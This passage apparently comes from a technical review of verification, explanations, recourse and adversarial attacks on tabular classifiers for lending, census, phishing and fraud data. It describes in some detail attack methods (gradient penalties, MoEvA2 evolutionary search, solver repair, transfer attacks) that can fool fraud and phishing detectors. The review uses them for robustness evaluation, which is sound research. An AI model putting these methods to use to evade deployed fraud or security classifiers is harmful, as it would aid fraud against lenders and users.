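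The idea of checking a model on a generator's output is older. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used a generator to define global robustness on realistic images, and the 2025 verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included a benchmark with a generator of road scenes. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, instead describe the relevant inputs by which units of the tested network are typically active. This requires no second network, but it makes the description depend on the model it is meant to check.

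*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that no standard generator of tabular data guarantees records that satisfy the stated constraints, and *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) reports that generated records violate them "very often". In the second paper's data on house sales, for example, homes in two expensive postcodes should cost more than \$400,000, but several generators produced cheaper ones. Adding a layer that enforces the constraints removed every violation, but someone had to write the constraints down first.

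### What an empty search proves

Izza and Marques-Silva object that a distribution can make a record unlikely but not impossible, and VeriFlow illustrates this. Its usual noise distribution gives every point a positive density, and so does the flow model, because it is invertible. On a table of people, it would give every record of a female husband some density, and the analyst would have to choose the line between typical and untypical records. Izza and Marques-Silva also knew of no clear way to build a distribution into an automated reasoner. SViM and VeriFlow have since provided two ways to do this, but they don't answer the main objection, that an impossible record is only made unlikely.

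A search for counterexamples can be useful without proving anything. Varshney and colleagues want counterexamples that help developers retrain or harden a model, and a developer can easily dismiss an unrealistic one, such as an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week for no pay. This argument is convincing for debugging, provided that someone checks the result against the known rules.

What a solver can prove depends on whether closeness to the data only ranks candidate pairs or also excludes some. SViM's likelihood score only ranks them, so if the solver finds no pair, none exists anywhere in the input space. The model is then not sensitive to $F$ at that gap, though smaller changes in its prediction may remain. Ahmad and colleagues prove the same for their encoding, which rounds the numbers in the leaves. The rounding can only admit extra pairs, so an empty result is reliable, but a reported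 pair may fall slightly short of the gap. With their settings, the shortfall was at most 0.125 on a required score of 0.62, so every reported pair still got opposite predictions.

Cavities exclude inputs from the search, and so does any limit on likelihood or reconstruction error. Such a limit may exclude inputs that can really occur, just as a false rule would, so a proof that covers everyone requires a second search without the limit.

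If that second search is too slow or finds only absurd records, held-out data can still give an estimate of how much the restricted proof covers. If 95% of held-out applicants lie inside the searched set, the proof covers about 95% of similar applicants. VeriFlow's experiments used the most typical 1%, which would leave out 99% of applicants even with a perfect flow model.

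## Guarantees about explanations and recourse

A refused loan applicant may ask which facts led to the refusal and what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Solvers can compute answers to precise versions of both questions, and the answers depend on which records count as possible.

### Two kinds of explanation

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the applicant's record and $\kappa$ the model. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of features $S$ whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are:

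$$x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v}) \qquad \text{for every } \mathbf{x}.$$

A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features $C$ such that changing only those features can alter the prediction:

$$\text{some } \mathbf{x} \text{ has } x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \notin C \;\text{ and }\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v}).$$

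Both sets must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from either one makes it lose its defining property. With input constraints, $\mathbf{x}$ ranges only over records that satisfy $\xi$.

The same solver query works for both definitions. The solver holds some features at the applicant's values and searches for a valid record with a different prediction. If none exists, the fixed features are sufficient; otherwise, changing the free features can alter the outcome. To find a minimal sufficient explanation, a program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, leaving a feature free only if the solver still finds no such record.

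Rules can shorten a sufficient explanation. Suppose the feature set $S$ is a minimal sufficient explanation without rules. Adding rules only removes records, so $S$ remains sufficient. Each feature is in $S$ because, without it, some record that matches the remaining features would get a different prediction. If the rules exclude all such records for one feature, the program can drop that feature. Every sufficient explanation without rules therefore contains one that is sufficient with them.

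For contrastive explanations the containment is reversed, so every explanation that is minimal with the rules contains one that is minimal without them. Suppose a set of features $C$ is minimal with the rules. Then some valid record differs from the applicant's only in $C$ and gets a different prediction. That record is still allowed without the rules, so changing the features in $C$ can still change the prediction. However, changing only some of them may now be enough, because the resulting record no longer has to be valid.

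Gorji and Rubin proved the first result for classifiers with yes/no features and two outcomes in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021; conference version 2022). Yu and colleagues extended it to any model that a solver can encode and added the result on contrastive explanations.

Both results allow the new explanation to use different features from the old one, not just more or fewer of them. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least two of three yes/no features $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an applicant has $a$ and $b$ but not $c$. Without rules, the only sufficient explanation is $\{a, b\}$. If a rule requires everyone without $c$ to have both $a$ and $b$, then $\{c\}$ is also sufficient, though it shares no features with $\{a, b\}$.

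Explanations also depend on how the rule is written into the formula. Gorji and Rubin use "if the record is valid, the model approves it", which is true of every impossible record, so no impossible record can invalidate an explanation. The alternative, "the record is valid and the model approves it", treats impossible records as refusals. An explanation of an approval then has to guarantee validity too, which makes it much longer. They tried both formulas on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, trained on data from 6,945 patients. For one patient, the shortest explanation had four conditions when they ignored the one-hot rules and three with the first formula. With the second, it had to list the patient's value in every category.

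### The separated man in the census table

Yu and colleagues illustrate both effects with a simplified version of Adult and a model that is a short list of rules:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is a man and not a Husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

Line 2 gives a low prediction for a separated man coded Not-in-family. Without input constraints, the sufficient explanation is his marital status, relationship and sex. Yu and colleagues then add the rule, taken from their six-record table, that every man coded Not-in-family is separated. Under this rule, his sex and relationship determine his marital status, so those two features are enough to explain the prediction.

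Without the rule, marital status alone is a contrastive explanation, because line 1 would give him a high prediction if he were married. But the record the solver finds is a married man whose relationship is still Not-in-family, which the rule forbids. Yu and colleagues give a larger explanation, marital status and relationship together, since changing both could make him a married Husband.

That answer is minimal only if a second rule from the same table, that husbands are married, also applies. With the first rule alone, the solver could make him a separated Husband, who gets a high prediction under line 3, so changing the relationship would be enough. Even with both rules, changing only his sex changes the prediction. Rules lengthen or remove the contrastive explanations that relied on impossible records and do not affect the others.

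The bachelors who break the mined rule don't invalidate the shorter sufficient explanation, because the model gives them a low prediction too. The explanation fails for a married man coded Not-in-family, who has the same sex and relationship values but gets a high prediction. Such a man is plausible, since Adult has a code for married people with an absent spouse. The explanation therefore depends on the rule that no man coded Not-in-family is married, which is weaker than the mined rule but still doubtful.

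### Measured effects

Yu and colleagues tested this on the 62 datasets from which they had mined rules. On each dataset, they trained lists of if-then rules, boosted trees, and neural networks with two-valued weights. Average test accuracy was between 76% and 80%. For every test record, they computed up to 20 of the smallest explanations of each kind, with and without mined rules of at most five parts. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation for Adult and for a lending dataset.

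| Data and model | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, rule list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Adult, neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Lending, rule list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
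| Lending, neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Individual records in the full experiment changed far more. The smallest sufficient explanation fell from 17 features to 2 for one neural network prediction, and the smallest contrastive explanation rose from 1 feature to 15 for one boosted-tree prediction. The average of 1.00 without rules means that changing one feature was enough to change the prediction for every applicant in the lending test. With the rules, the average for boosted trees doubles, so many of those single changes produced records that the rules forbid.

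Yu and colleagues also used the rules to grade three popular explanation tools that offer no guarantees. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for random variations of a record. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the features. Anchor looks for conditions under which sampled records nearly always get the same prediction. Yu and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if its features were sufficient for the prediction. For LIME and SHAP, they treated the features whose weights favoured the prediction as the explanation.

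| Tool | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The tools gave the same explanations in both tests, and the scores rose because the rules disqualified many of the counterexamples that had refuted those explanations. The old scores were too low if they counted impossible people as counterexamples, but the rules may also have excluded some real people, which would make the new scores too high. Yu and colleagues did not measure how many real people the whole rule set excludes, so the correct scores could be anywhere between the old and new ones. An explanation can also be correct but poor because it contains many more features than necessary, as most of the correct explanations from all three tools did. A long list of features is more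 likely to be sufficient simply because it is long.

A false mined rule poses the same risk for the shorter sufficient explanations, but for contrastive explanations it can only exclude real alternatives.

A given explanation rarely needs all 2,000 rules, and Yu and colleagues describe how to find the ones it does need. The program first checks whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If it isn't, the program removes the rules one at a time and puts a rule back only if the explanation fails without it. Every remaining rule is necessary, and a loan officer can read those few and reject the explanation if one of them is false. On Adult, over 95% of the rules found this way had five parts or fewer.

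### When a shorter explanation is worse

Suppose a model uses only the sex column and predicts a low income for every woman. Without rules, the only minimal sufficient explanation for a wife's low prediction is her sex. With the rule that wives are female, "she is coded Wife" is also a minimal sufficient explanation, although the model never uses the column containing that code. A lender could give her this explanation, with a proof attached, without revealing that the model uses sex.

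*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) calls such explanations superfluous and raises two further objections to the simple definition. The first is that some explanations are redundant. If a model approves everyone who is female or pregnant, a pregnant woman gets both "female" and "pregnant" as explanations, but the second covers only part of the group that the first covers. The second objection is that there can be exponentially many explanations. In the paper's example, a model reads only one of $n$ yes/no features, and a rule says that this feature is 1 exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are 1. For a record of all 1s with $n = 20$, any ten of the other 19 features form a sufficient explanation, which makes 92,378 explanations in addition to the feature the model reads.

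Their remedy is to compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of valid records that share the applicant's values on the chosen features. They propose three definitions, each stricter than the one before:

- A *coverage-based* explanation is sufficient, and no other sufficient explanation covers all the same valid records and more.
- A *minimal* coverage-based explanation also contains no unnecessary features.
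- A *preferred* one is the single explanation kept when several minimal ones cover exactly the same records.

In the wife example, "female" covers all women and "Wife" covers only some of them, so only "female" remains as an explanation. In the 20-feature example, the only remaining explanation is the one feature that the model uses.

Gorji and Rubin had considered a similar requirement but rejected it because it can remove the shortest explanations. In their head-injury example, the three-condition explanation includes the patient's age band. The four-condition one only excludes two other bands, so it covers more patients. They return both, whereas Cooper and Amgoud's definition would discard the shorter one. For an applicant who suspects discrimination, coverage seems the better criterion because it prevents a proxy from replacing the feature it stands for. Coverage doesn't help if the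 proxy and the protected feature cover the same people, because the preferred definition then allows either.

The stricter definitions make the problem harder. Without rules, checking that a set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete. One record can refute the claim, and a SAT solver can search for that record in a single query. Checking that an explanation has the best coverage requires showing that *every* candidate with greater coverage fails, and each candidate needs its own counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, which most researchers believe makes it harder than anything one SAT query can settle. Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most $n$ calls to a solver for this harder problem, where $n$ is the number of features. Finding a minimal or preferred one takes up to $2n$ additional SAT queries.

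They also offer a faster version that checks only the records in a sample. With $m$ records and $n$ features, testing whether an explanation is sufficient takes about $mn$ steps, or under 700,000 for the full Adult dataset, and finding one with the best coverage takes about $m^2n^2$. This version works for any model, but its guarantee holds only for the sample. Explanations of different predictions can also contradict each other. If a sample contains mice and eagles, "it feeds its young milk" explains why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is a mammal.

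### Changes that an applicant can make

A contrastive explanation may show that a loan applicant would have been approved at a different age, but this does little to help them get the loan. *Recourse* means that the applicant can get approval by making changes that are possible for them.

American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many pick the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found that these lists can consist entirely of features that applicants cannot use to gain approval. For one applicant in a public credit dataset, SHAP picked four features that either could not be changed, like age, or could be changed but would never lead to approval. Changing either of two other features, monthly income or having multiple credit lines, could have led to approval by itself.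 The paper proposes ranking each feature by the share of its possible changes that lead to approval. If an applicant with three loans would be approved with two loans or none but not with one, the number of loans scores two thirds.

When every feature scores zero, the applicant may need to change several at once, or may have no route at all. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, show how to prove the second. They start from the applicant's *reachable set*, which contains every record that the applicant could attain:

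$$R(\mathbf{v}) = \{\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{a} : \mathbf{a} \text{ is a possible change from } \mathbf{v}\}.$$

The smallest example has two yes/no features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 people with "yes" for both, 27 defaulted, so the most accurate model refuses all 42. Each person's reachable set contains only their present record, so nothing they do can change the outcome.

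For larger tables, the program builds the set as follows:

1. Write the rules about possible changes into a mixed-integer program.
2. Ask the solver for the smallest possible change, and add the resulting record to the list.
3. Forbid that change and ask again.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no change is left.

The program then runs the model on every record in the list. If the model approves at least one, the applicant has recourse. If it approves none, the applicant provably has no recourse when the list is complete, and the program abstains when it is incomplete. The proof works for any model, even one that the auditor can only query, because the solver never has to encode the model. The same list can be reused for any later model.

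The list grows exponentially with the number of features, so Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups so that no rule connects one group to another, then list the possibilities for each group separately and combine them. If one group has four possibilities and another has five, the solver has to find only nine possibilities, which combine into 20 records. Rules between features reduce this advantage because they merge groups.

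The number of errors a model makes can sometimes guarantee that an applicant has recourse. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and 30 of them have records that the applicant could reach. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 30 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 30, so the applicant has recourse. Kothari and colleagues prove this for any model and any labelled dataset.

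### How the linked features enter

The rules about changes include the familiar ones, such as immutability and one-hot encoding, and some that describe consequences. A borrower cannot choose to be older, but two more years of account history make the borrower at least two years older. Writing $a$ for the change in each feature, this becomes

$$a_{\text{history}} \le a_{\text{age}}.$$

A model that penalises people over 60 may therefore refuse a 59-year-old whose only other option is to wait.

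Such rules are easy to get wrong. For the rule that people without a job work zero hours, Kothari and colleagues print an inequality equivalent to employed ≤ 168 × hours, where 168 is the number of hours in a week. This allows an unemployed person to work 40 hours. The correct inequality is hours ≤ 168 × employed, and Cheon, Friedler and Ustun state the corresponding rule for savings accounts correctly. The error may be only in the printed table.

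Like other claims about all inputs, a proof that someone has no recourse still holds if a true rule is left out, but may not hold if a false rule is included. Kothari and colleagues use only rules they consider true of everyone, and recommend using the results to flag bad models rather than to certify good ones.

Some of the published rules look false. In one dataset, a debt ratio of 1 or more can never fall below 1, though people do pay off debts. In another, a change in whether someone has two or more credit accounts with a balance causes the same change in whether they have two or more accounts at all. Under this rule, someone who pays off a credit card must also give up the card. The true rule compares the values instead of the changes. It requires only that accounts with a balance never outnumber all accounts, so people can keep a card they have paid off.

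### Results on lending data

Kothari and colleagues audited three types of model on three credit datasets: a home equity loan dataset, German Credit, and the larger Give Me Some Credit. The table shows the share of refused applicants who they proved had no recourse.

| Data | Records | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
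| German Credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The debt-ratio rule belongs to the last dataset and the credit-card rule to the first, so some of these proofs may fail for real applicants. Comparisons between models on the same data are more reliable because every model is evaluated on the same reachable sets. On the home equity data, boosted trees and the random forest ranked applicants about equally well, so a lender could choose the boosted trees and leave fewer people without recourse. On Give Me Some Credit, almost everyone had recourse under the forest, but it was clearly worse at ranking applicants.

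The audit also found failures in two tools that recommend changes to refused applicants. DiCE, which works with any model, recommended an impossible change to 42.1% of those refused by the boosted trees on the home equity data, and found no change for another 21.1% who did have recourse. AR handles only linear models and rules about single features. With rules about immutability, whole numbers and ranges, it found a change for 99.9% of those refused by the logistic regression. This fell to 85.9% when Kothari and colleagues added limits on the direction of change. Under the full set of rules, including those that link features, 77.8% actually had recourse.

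### Whole groups without recourse

An audit of existing records can miss people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVer, a program that checks every possible member of a group. It searches for the largest box of feature values in which nobody has recourse. If it finds none, everyone in the group has recourse.

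The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. If a list of inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction. Suppose a model approves people when savings − 3 × old ≥ 0, where the savings level is at most 2 and "old" is 1 for everyone in the group. Adding savings − 3 × old ≥ 0, −savings ≥ −2 and 3 × old ≥ 3 gives 0 ≥ 1, so nobody in the group can get approval. ReVer searches for the box and the multipliers together.

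The lemma applies to real numbers, while most of these features are whole numbers. Lawless and colleagues prove that the difference doesn't matter for many common rules, including one-hot encoding and rules like "open accounts never exceed total accounts". But their proof excludes rules that link one category to another, such as "husbands are male". For those rules, the program may have to handle each combination of values separately.

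The test on the home equity data covered 155 groups defined by features that people can't change. An audit of the training records found recourse for everyone it checked in 91.6% of the groups, but ReVer proved recourse for all possible members in only 54.2%. ReVer took less than five seconds on average, though it handles only linear models.

The method also needs no data. Lawless and colleagues ran it on Pennsylvania's published score for the risk of reoffending, and let everything except age and sex change. They found two groups that can never get a low-risk rating, whatever their criminal history. Men aged 21 to 25 are one example.

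### Sampling instead of listing

Continuous features have too many values to list, so *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) draws random records from the reachable set and estimates the share that the model approves. If the model refuses all of 299 sampled records, one can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 1% of the set. Sampling can also account for uncertain consequences, such as savings that will probably rise when income does.

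A guarantee from sampling is weaker than a proof that no route exists. An applicant needs only one route, and a sample can easily miss a combination of changes that makes up a thousandth of the possibilities. On German Credit, where every reachable record could be listed for comparison, a test with 30 samples and a threshold of 10% detected 88% of the applicants below the threshold and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

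Cheon and colleagues applied the method to 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. They allowed each person's criminal history to be reduced, even to none, under rules that kept related features consistent, such as requiring someone with no arrests to have no felonies. Of those predicted to reoffend, 17.3% still had practically no chance of a different prediction. When the researchers lifted one rule at a time, the predictions became much more responsive if age at release or a record of drug abuse could change, so the model evidently relied on those features for these people.

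Impossible records can distort the share of changes that succeed, just as they distort counts of failures. In a test on detecting automated Twitter accounts, Cheon and colleagues replaced the exact rules with a looser, convex set that was easier to search. The check then found no accounts that could easily evade the chosen model, compared with 57.1% under the exact rules. An account counted as unable to evade easily if fewer than 5% of its allowed changes succeeded, and adding impossible changes that fail can push the share below that limit.

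## Robustness tests that respect lending rules

Recourse tools look for changes that would win approval, so that applicants can make them. Robustness tests, most of which are attacks, look for similar changes to find out whether small edits to a record can fool the model.

A successful attack shows that the model is not locally robust at a given record, provided the altered record is valid and within the permitted distance. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because a longer search might succeed. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that one model for detecting hijacked computers from network traffic kept 94% accuracy through 100 rounds of the paper's search. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000.

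Even when a counterexample is genuine, the model may be right to change its prediction. The limit in that paper is a straight-line distance of 0.5, so if every feature runs from 0 to 1, a single feature can move by half its range. Someone who asks for a much smaller loan, for example, may be a better risk.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

A gradient attack changes the features in small steps, each in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. To make the attack respect rules, Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021 to translate each rule into a *penalty*, a number that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it doesn't.

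| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $A \le B$ | $\max(0,\, A - B)$ |
| $A = B$ | $\lvert A - B \rvert$ |
| $A$ takes one of several values | distance from $A$ to the nearest of them |
| Two rules both hold | sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | the smaller of their penalties |

A borrower listed with 11 open accounts but only 8 accounts in total gets a penalty of 3. The earlier example, an \$11,000 loan with the instalment of a \$10,000 loan, gets a penalty of 33.22, which is the error in the instalment in dollars.

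With $d = 1$ for people with a doctorate, the rule that they are at least 24 gets nearly the same expression as when a verifier folds it into the property:

$$\min\big(d,\; \max(0,\, 24 - \text{age})\big).$$

For a 17-year-old with a doctorate, the penalty is the smaller of 1, which comes from $d$, and 7, which comes from age. The attack can therefore lower the penalty only by removing the doctorate. If the programmer rescales ages by dividing them by 73, the age part shrinks to about 0.1, and the attack raises the age instead. The choice of units thus influences which records the attack tries. Both edits satisfy the rule, but they may affect the prediction differently.

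The attack uses gradient ascent to maximize the model's error minus the total constraint penalty. On a Lending Club network, it satisfied the constraints for 61.7% of the attacked loans and fooled the model for 22.0%, but it did both for only 9.9%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, both would occur for about 13.6% of the loans, so the two aims seem to conflict. On the network traffic data, which has 360 relations between features, the attack never succeeded. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the many penalties, whose gradients can point in opposite directions.

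### Evolutionary search and repair

Their second attack, MoEvA2, uses no gradients and needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it also works on random forests:

1. Start with many copies of the original record, which is valid.
2. Combine pairs of records to produce new ones, and change some values at random without breaking any rule about a single feature.
3. Score each record on three things: the model's prediction, the distance from the original and the total penalty.
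4. Keep the records that offer the best trade-offs between the three, and repeat.

It found a valid counterexample for 97.5% of the loans on the neural network and 41.5% on a random forest.

The 2024 attack combines a gradient stage with an evolutionary search. After each gradient step, it recalculates any feature that a rule fixes exactly, such as the instalment, from the other features. It still handles inequalities with penalties. The gradient stage halves its step size when progress stalls, and it starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. The slower evolutionary search then runs only on the records that withstand the gradient stage. On Lending Club models, the gradient stage took between 1 and 5 seconds, the evolutionary search alone between 49 and 124, and the combination between 10 and 83.

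### Moving the result onto mined rules

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov and colleagues apply the rules after a gradient attack. The attack keeps numbers whole and categories properly encoded, and it moves each numeric feature by at most one thirtieth of its range, which is about two and a half years for age in Adult. An optional stage freezes the least useful features one by one, which can halve the number of changed features. If the result breaks a mined denial constraint, the solver Z3 looks for nearby values that satisfy every constraint. Z3 may alter at most half of the features, beginning with those that satisfy the fewest constraints, and a binary search keeps the number of altered features low.

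The earlier attempt to repair attacked loan records with Gurobi produced none that the model still misclassified. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this problem partly because their first stage changes few features, so the solver has less to undo.

An attack's success under mined rules is weaker evidence than success under known ones, because mined rules fail to exclude some impossible records. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore tried to build the records that the attack proposed by editing the pages of 11 real phishing websites by hand. This worked for up to about 55% of the sites. The mined constraints did no better than changing as few features as possible, because they missed subtle dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link.

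### What happens without the rules

Attacks that ignore the rules mostly produce invalid inputs. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the outputs of a standard gradient attack broke rules mined from network traffic and phishing data. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack produced values as high as 247,739 in a categorical column.

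In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) report that only 0.1% of one gradient attack's outputs on Lending Club data were valid. The instalment formula alone could explain this, since changing any one of its four quantities breaks it. Another attack on the same type of network produced 38.9% valid outputs, so the 0.1% figure reflects the attack at least as much as the data.

An attack that ignores lending rules can produce loan applications that break them. Counting these as successful attacks makes the model look too fragile, but simply discarding them makes it look too robust, because an attacker who knows the rules would have searched for valid applications instead. Credit researchers still run tests that don't enforce all the rules. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks on peer-to-peer lending models "do not fully encode feasibility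 constraints" and calls for attacks that do.

### Lending Club models under attack

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues ran the combined attack on five neural network designs. They trained each design both normally and by *adversarial training*, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. Accuracy here is the share of written-off loans that the model flags, and an attack that produces an invalid record counts as failed.

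| Design | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With normal training, four of the five designs lose nearly all their accuracy under the newer attack. The older penalty attack had left the accuracy of all five unchanged, so these four had seemed robust only because that attack was weak. STG is the exception. It learns to ignore features it doesn't need and may depend less on those the attack can change, but the experiment doesn't test this.

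The robustness measure ignores loans that borrowers repaid, so a model can improve its score by flagging more loans. Adversarial training appears to help TabTransformer and RLN on this measure, but TabTransformer's accuracy over all loans fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. A version of STG trained on attacked and synthetic records flagged 83.3% of the written-off loans, but it also flagged so many good ones that its accuracy over all loans was only 50.5%. TabNet failed in the opposite way, predicting that every borrower would repay.

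The same attack also defeats newer models called *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained on synthetic tables and read a set of labelled records as examples when they make a prediction. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two of them on Lending Club data with 10,000 examples. TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 9.0%, and TabICL's fell from 59.6% to 10.2%. The accuracy of boosted trees fell to a similar level, from 67.9% to 10.3%, while a random forest kept an accuracy of 27.5%.

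An attacker can fool the foundation model TabICL without having access to it. Loans altered to fool VIME reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly lower than a direct attack did. As a defence, the researchers replaced some of the examples with attacked versions, which raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%.

### One model, four tests

Zeng and colleagues kept the model and the attack fixed and varied the treatment of the rules. Their gradient attack takes ten steps and may move each feature by 0.1, which for numeric features is a tenth of a standard deviation. They ran it in four ways:

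- *Unconstrained*: the attack ignores the rules.
- *Filtered*: only the valid outputs of the unconstrained attack count.
- *Repaired*: the program restores a broken rule after every step. For Lending Club, it recalculates the instalment.
- *Repaired and masked*: in addition, the attacker may change only what a borrower or cardholder controls, such as the loan amount but not credit bureau records.

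The table gives the number of valid records whose prediction changed, averaged over three runs, and the model's PR-AUC, which measures how well it ranks bad loans or fraudulent payments above good ones. The second dataset, IEEE-CIS, contains online card payments.

| Test | Lending Club: valid changes | Lending Club: score | Card payments: valid changes | Card payments: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
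| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| Filtered | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0.0 | 0.433 |
| Repaired | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repaired and masked | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

The attack finds thousands of counterexamples for the Lending Club model when it includes a repair step, but almost none remain when its results are only filtered. Surprisingly, the mask increases the number of valid counterexamples, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. The total number of changed predictions, valid or not, is about 2,830 with or without the mask. Repairing the instalment still left some records that broke other rules, and the mask probably prevented this by freezing features such as the account counts.

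A score of 0.105 is about the lowest possible when one loan in five goes bad, so the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. To get such a score, the attack must also have made good loans look bad, which no applicant would want, so the result overstates what borrowers could do. The count of valid records may also be too high. The only one-hot rule that Zeng and colleagues mention for Lending Club concerns the loan term, so a loan whose purpose is nine tenths one category and one tenth another might pass as valid.

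Zeng and colleagues also report that filtering changes which type of model looks best. Under an attack that needs only the model's outputs, the neural network ranked first of three on card payments and boosted trees ranked last. Filtering reversed the order. But the filtered scores are hard to interpret as robustness. Zeng and colleagues describe removing invalid records, yet in the table above, where the gradient attack produced no valid payments, the filtered score equals the score without an attack. This is consistent with replacing invalid records with the originals rather than removing them. If so, a filtered ranking may mainly show which model performs best without an attack. The third type, an ensemble that averages the predictions of a neural network, boosted trees and logistic regression, scored 0.030 on card payments under the repaired and masked attack, compared with 0.412 for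 the neural network. They give no such result for boosted trees alone, so the full ranking under an attack that obeys the rules remains unknown.

### How much the rules protect a model

True rules can only remove counterexamples, but researchers disagree about how much protection this provides.

Sheatsley and colleagues argue that constraints on inputs make models substantially more robust. They attacked models with a gradient method, then used a solver to change the invalid outputs so that they satisfied the constraints. This restored up to 34% of the accuracy of their phishing model. However, the solver could change at most a fifth of the features. It failed to repair about 40% of the phishing records, and these were counted as correctly classified.

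Ben-Tov and colleagues list the published phishing result as 60% of records valid and 60% both valid and misclassified. By those figures, the model misclassified every repaired record, and the attack failed only when a record could not be repaired. Sheatsley and colleagues report, however, that the model classified many repaired records correctly when the attack took fewer steps. They also designed a second attack that changes one feature at a time. Its outputs could nearly always be repaired, and the model still classified 40% of them correctly.

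With rules from the same mining algorithm, CaFA raised the share of valid, misclassified phishing records to 87.6%. This share includes the sites that the model gets wrong without any attack, about 5% of the total. A standard gradient attack with better settings reached 67.1%. Most of the earlier protection therefore disappeared when the attack improved.

There is stronger evidence that the rules protect a model when they stop an attacker from changing the features that matter. For the neural network on card payments, the mask cut the valid changes from 93.7 to 4.3 and brought the score almost back to normal, though the ensemble's low score shows no such protection. Correct one-hot codes can also help. On a set of simulated card payments, the score was 0.626 without an attack, 0.005 under the unconstrained attack and 0.440 under the repaired one. However, the limit of 0.1 is too small to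 change a category, so the repair always restores the original one. These tests also used only ten gradient steps, and a search like MoEvA2 might find attacks that they missed.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried to protect a model by adding rules. They gave it new yes/no features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and required attacked records to keep the new features consistent with the existing ones. The MoEvA2 attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on Lending Club and from 100% to zero on network traffic.

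These rules exclude no loan application, because the lender can calculate the new features from the old ones. They make the search harder by requiring several features to change together, and changing a yes/no answer may also use up the permitted distance. A repair step that recalculates the new features would remove the first obstacle. A better attack may therefore remove part of the measured protection, as happened with the five neural network designs.

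For Lending Club, the evidence suggests that the rules leave most of the weakness in place. Borrowers control some of the features these models rely on, and the instalment formula doesn't stop them from asking for a different loan. On card payments, the rules removed most of the weakness for the neural network but not for the ensemble, so a lender can't tell from the rules alone whether a model is protected.

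### When an attack limits a certificate

An attack can also show how much a verifier could hope to prove. For the same model, the same records and the same permitted changes,

$$\text{share certified} \;\le\; \text{share truly robust} \;\le\; \text{share that survives the attack}.$$

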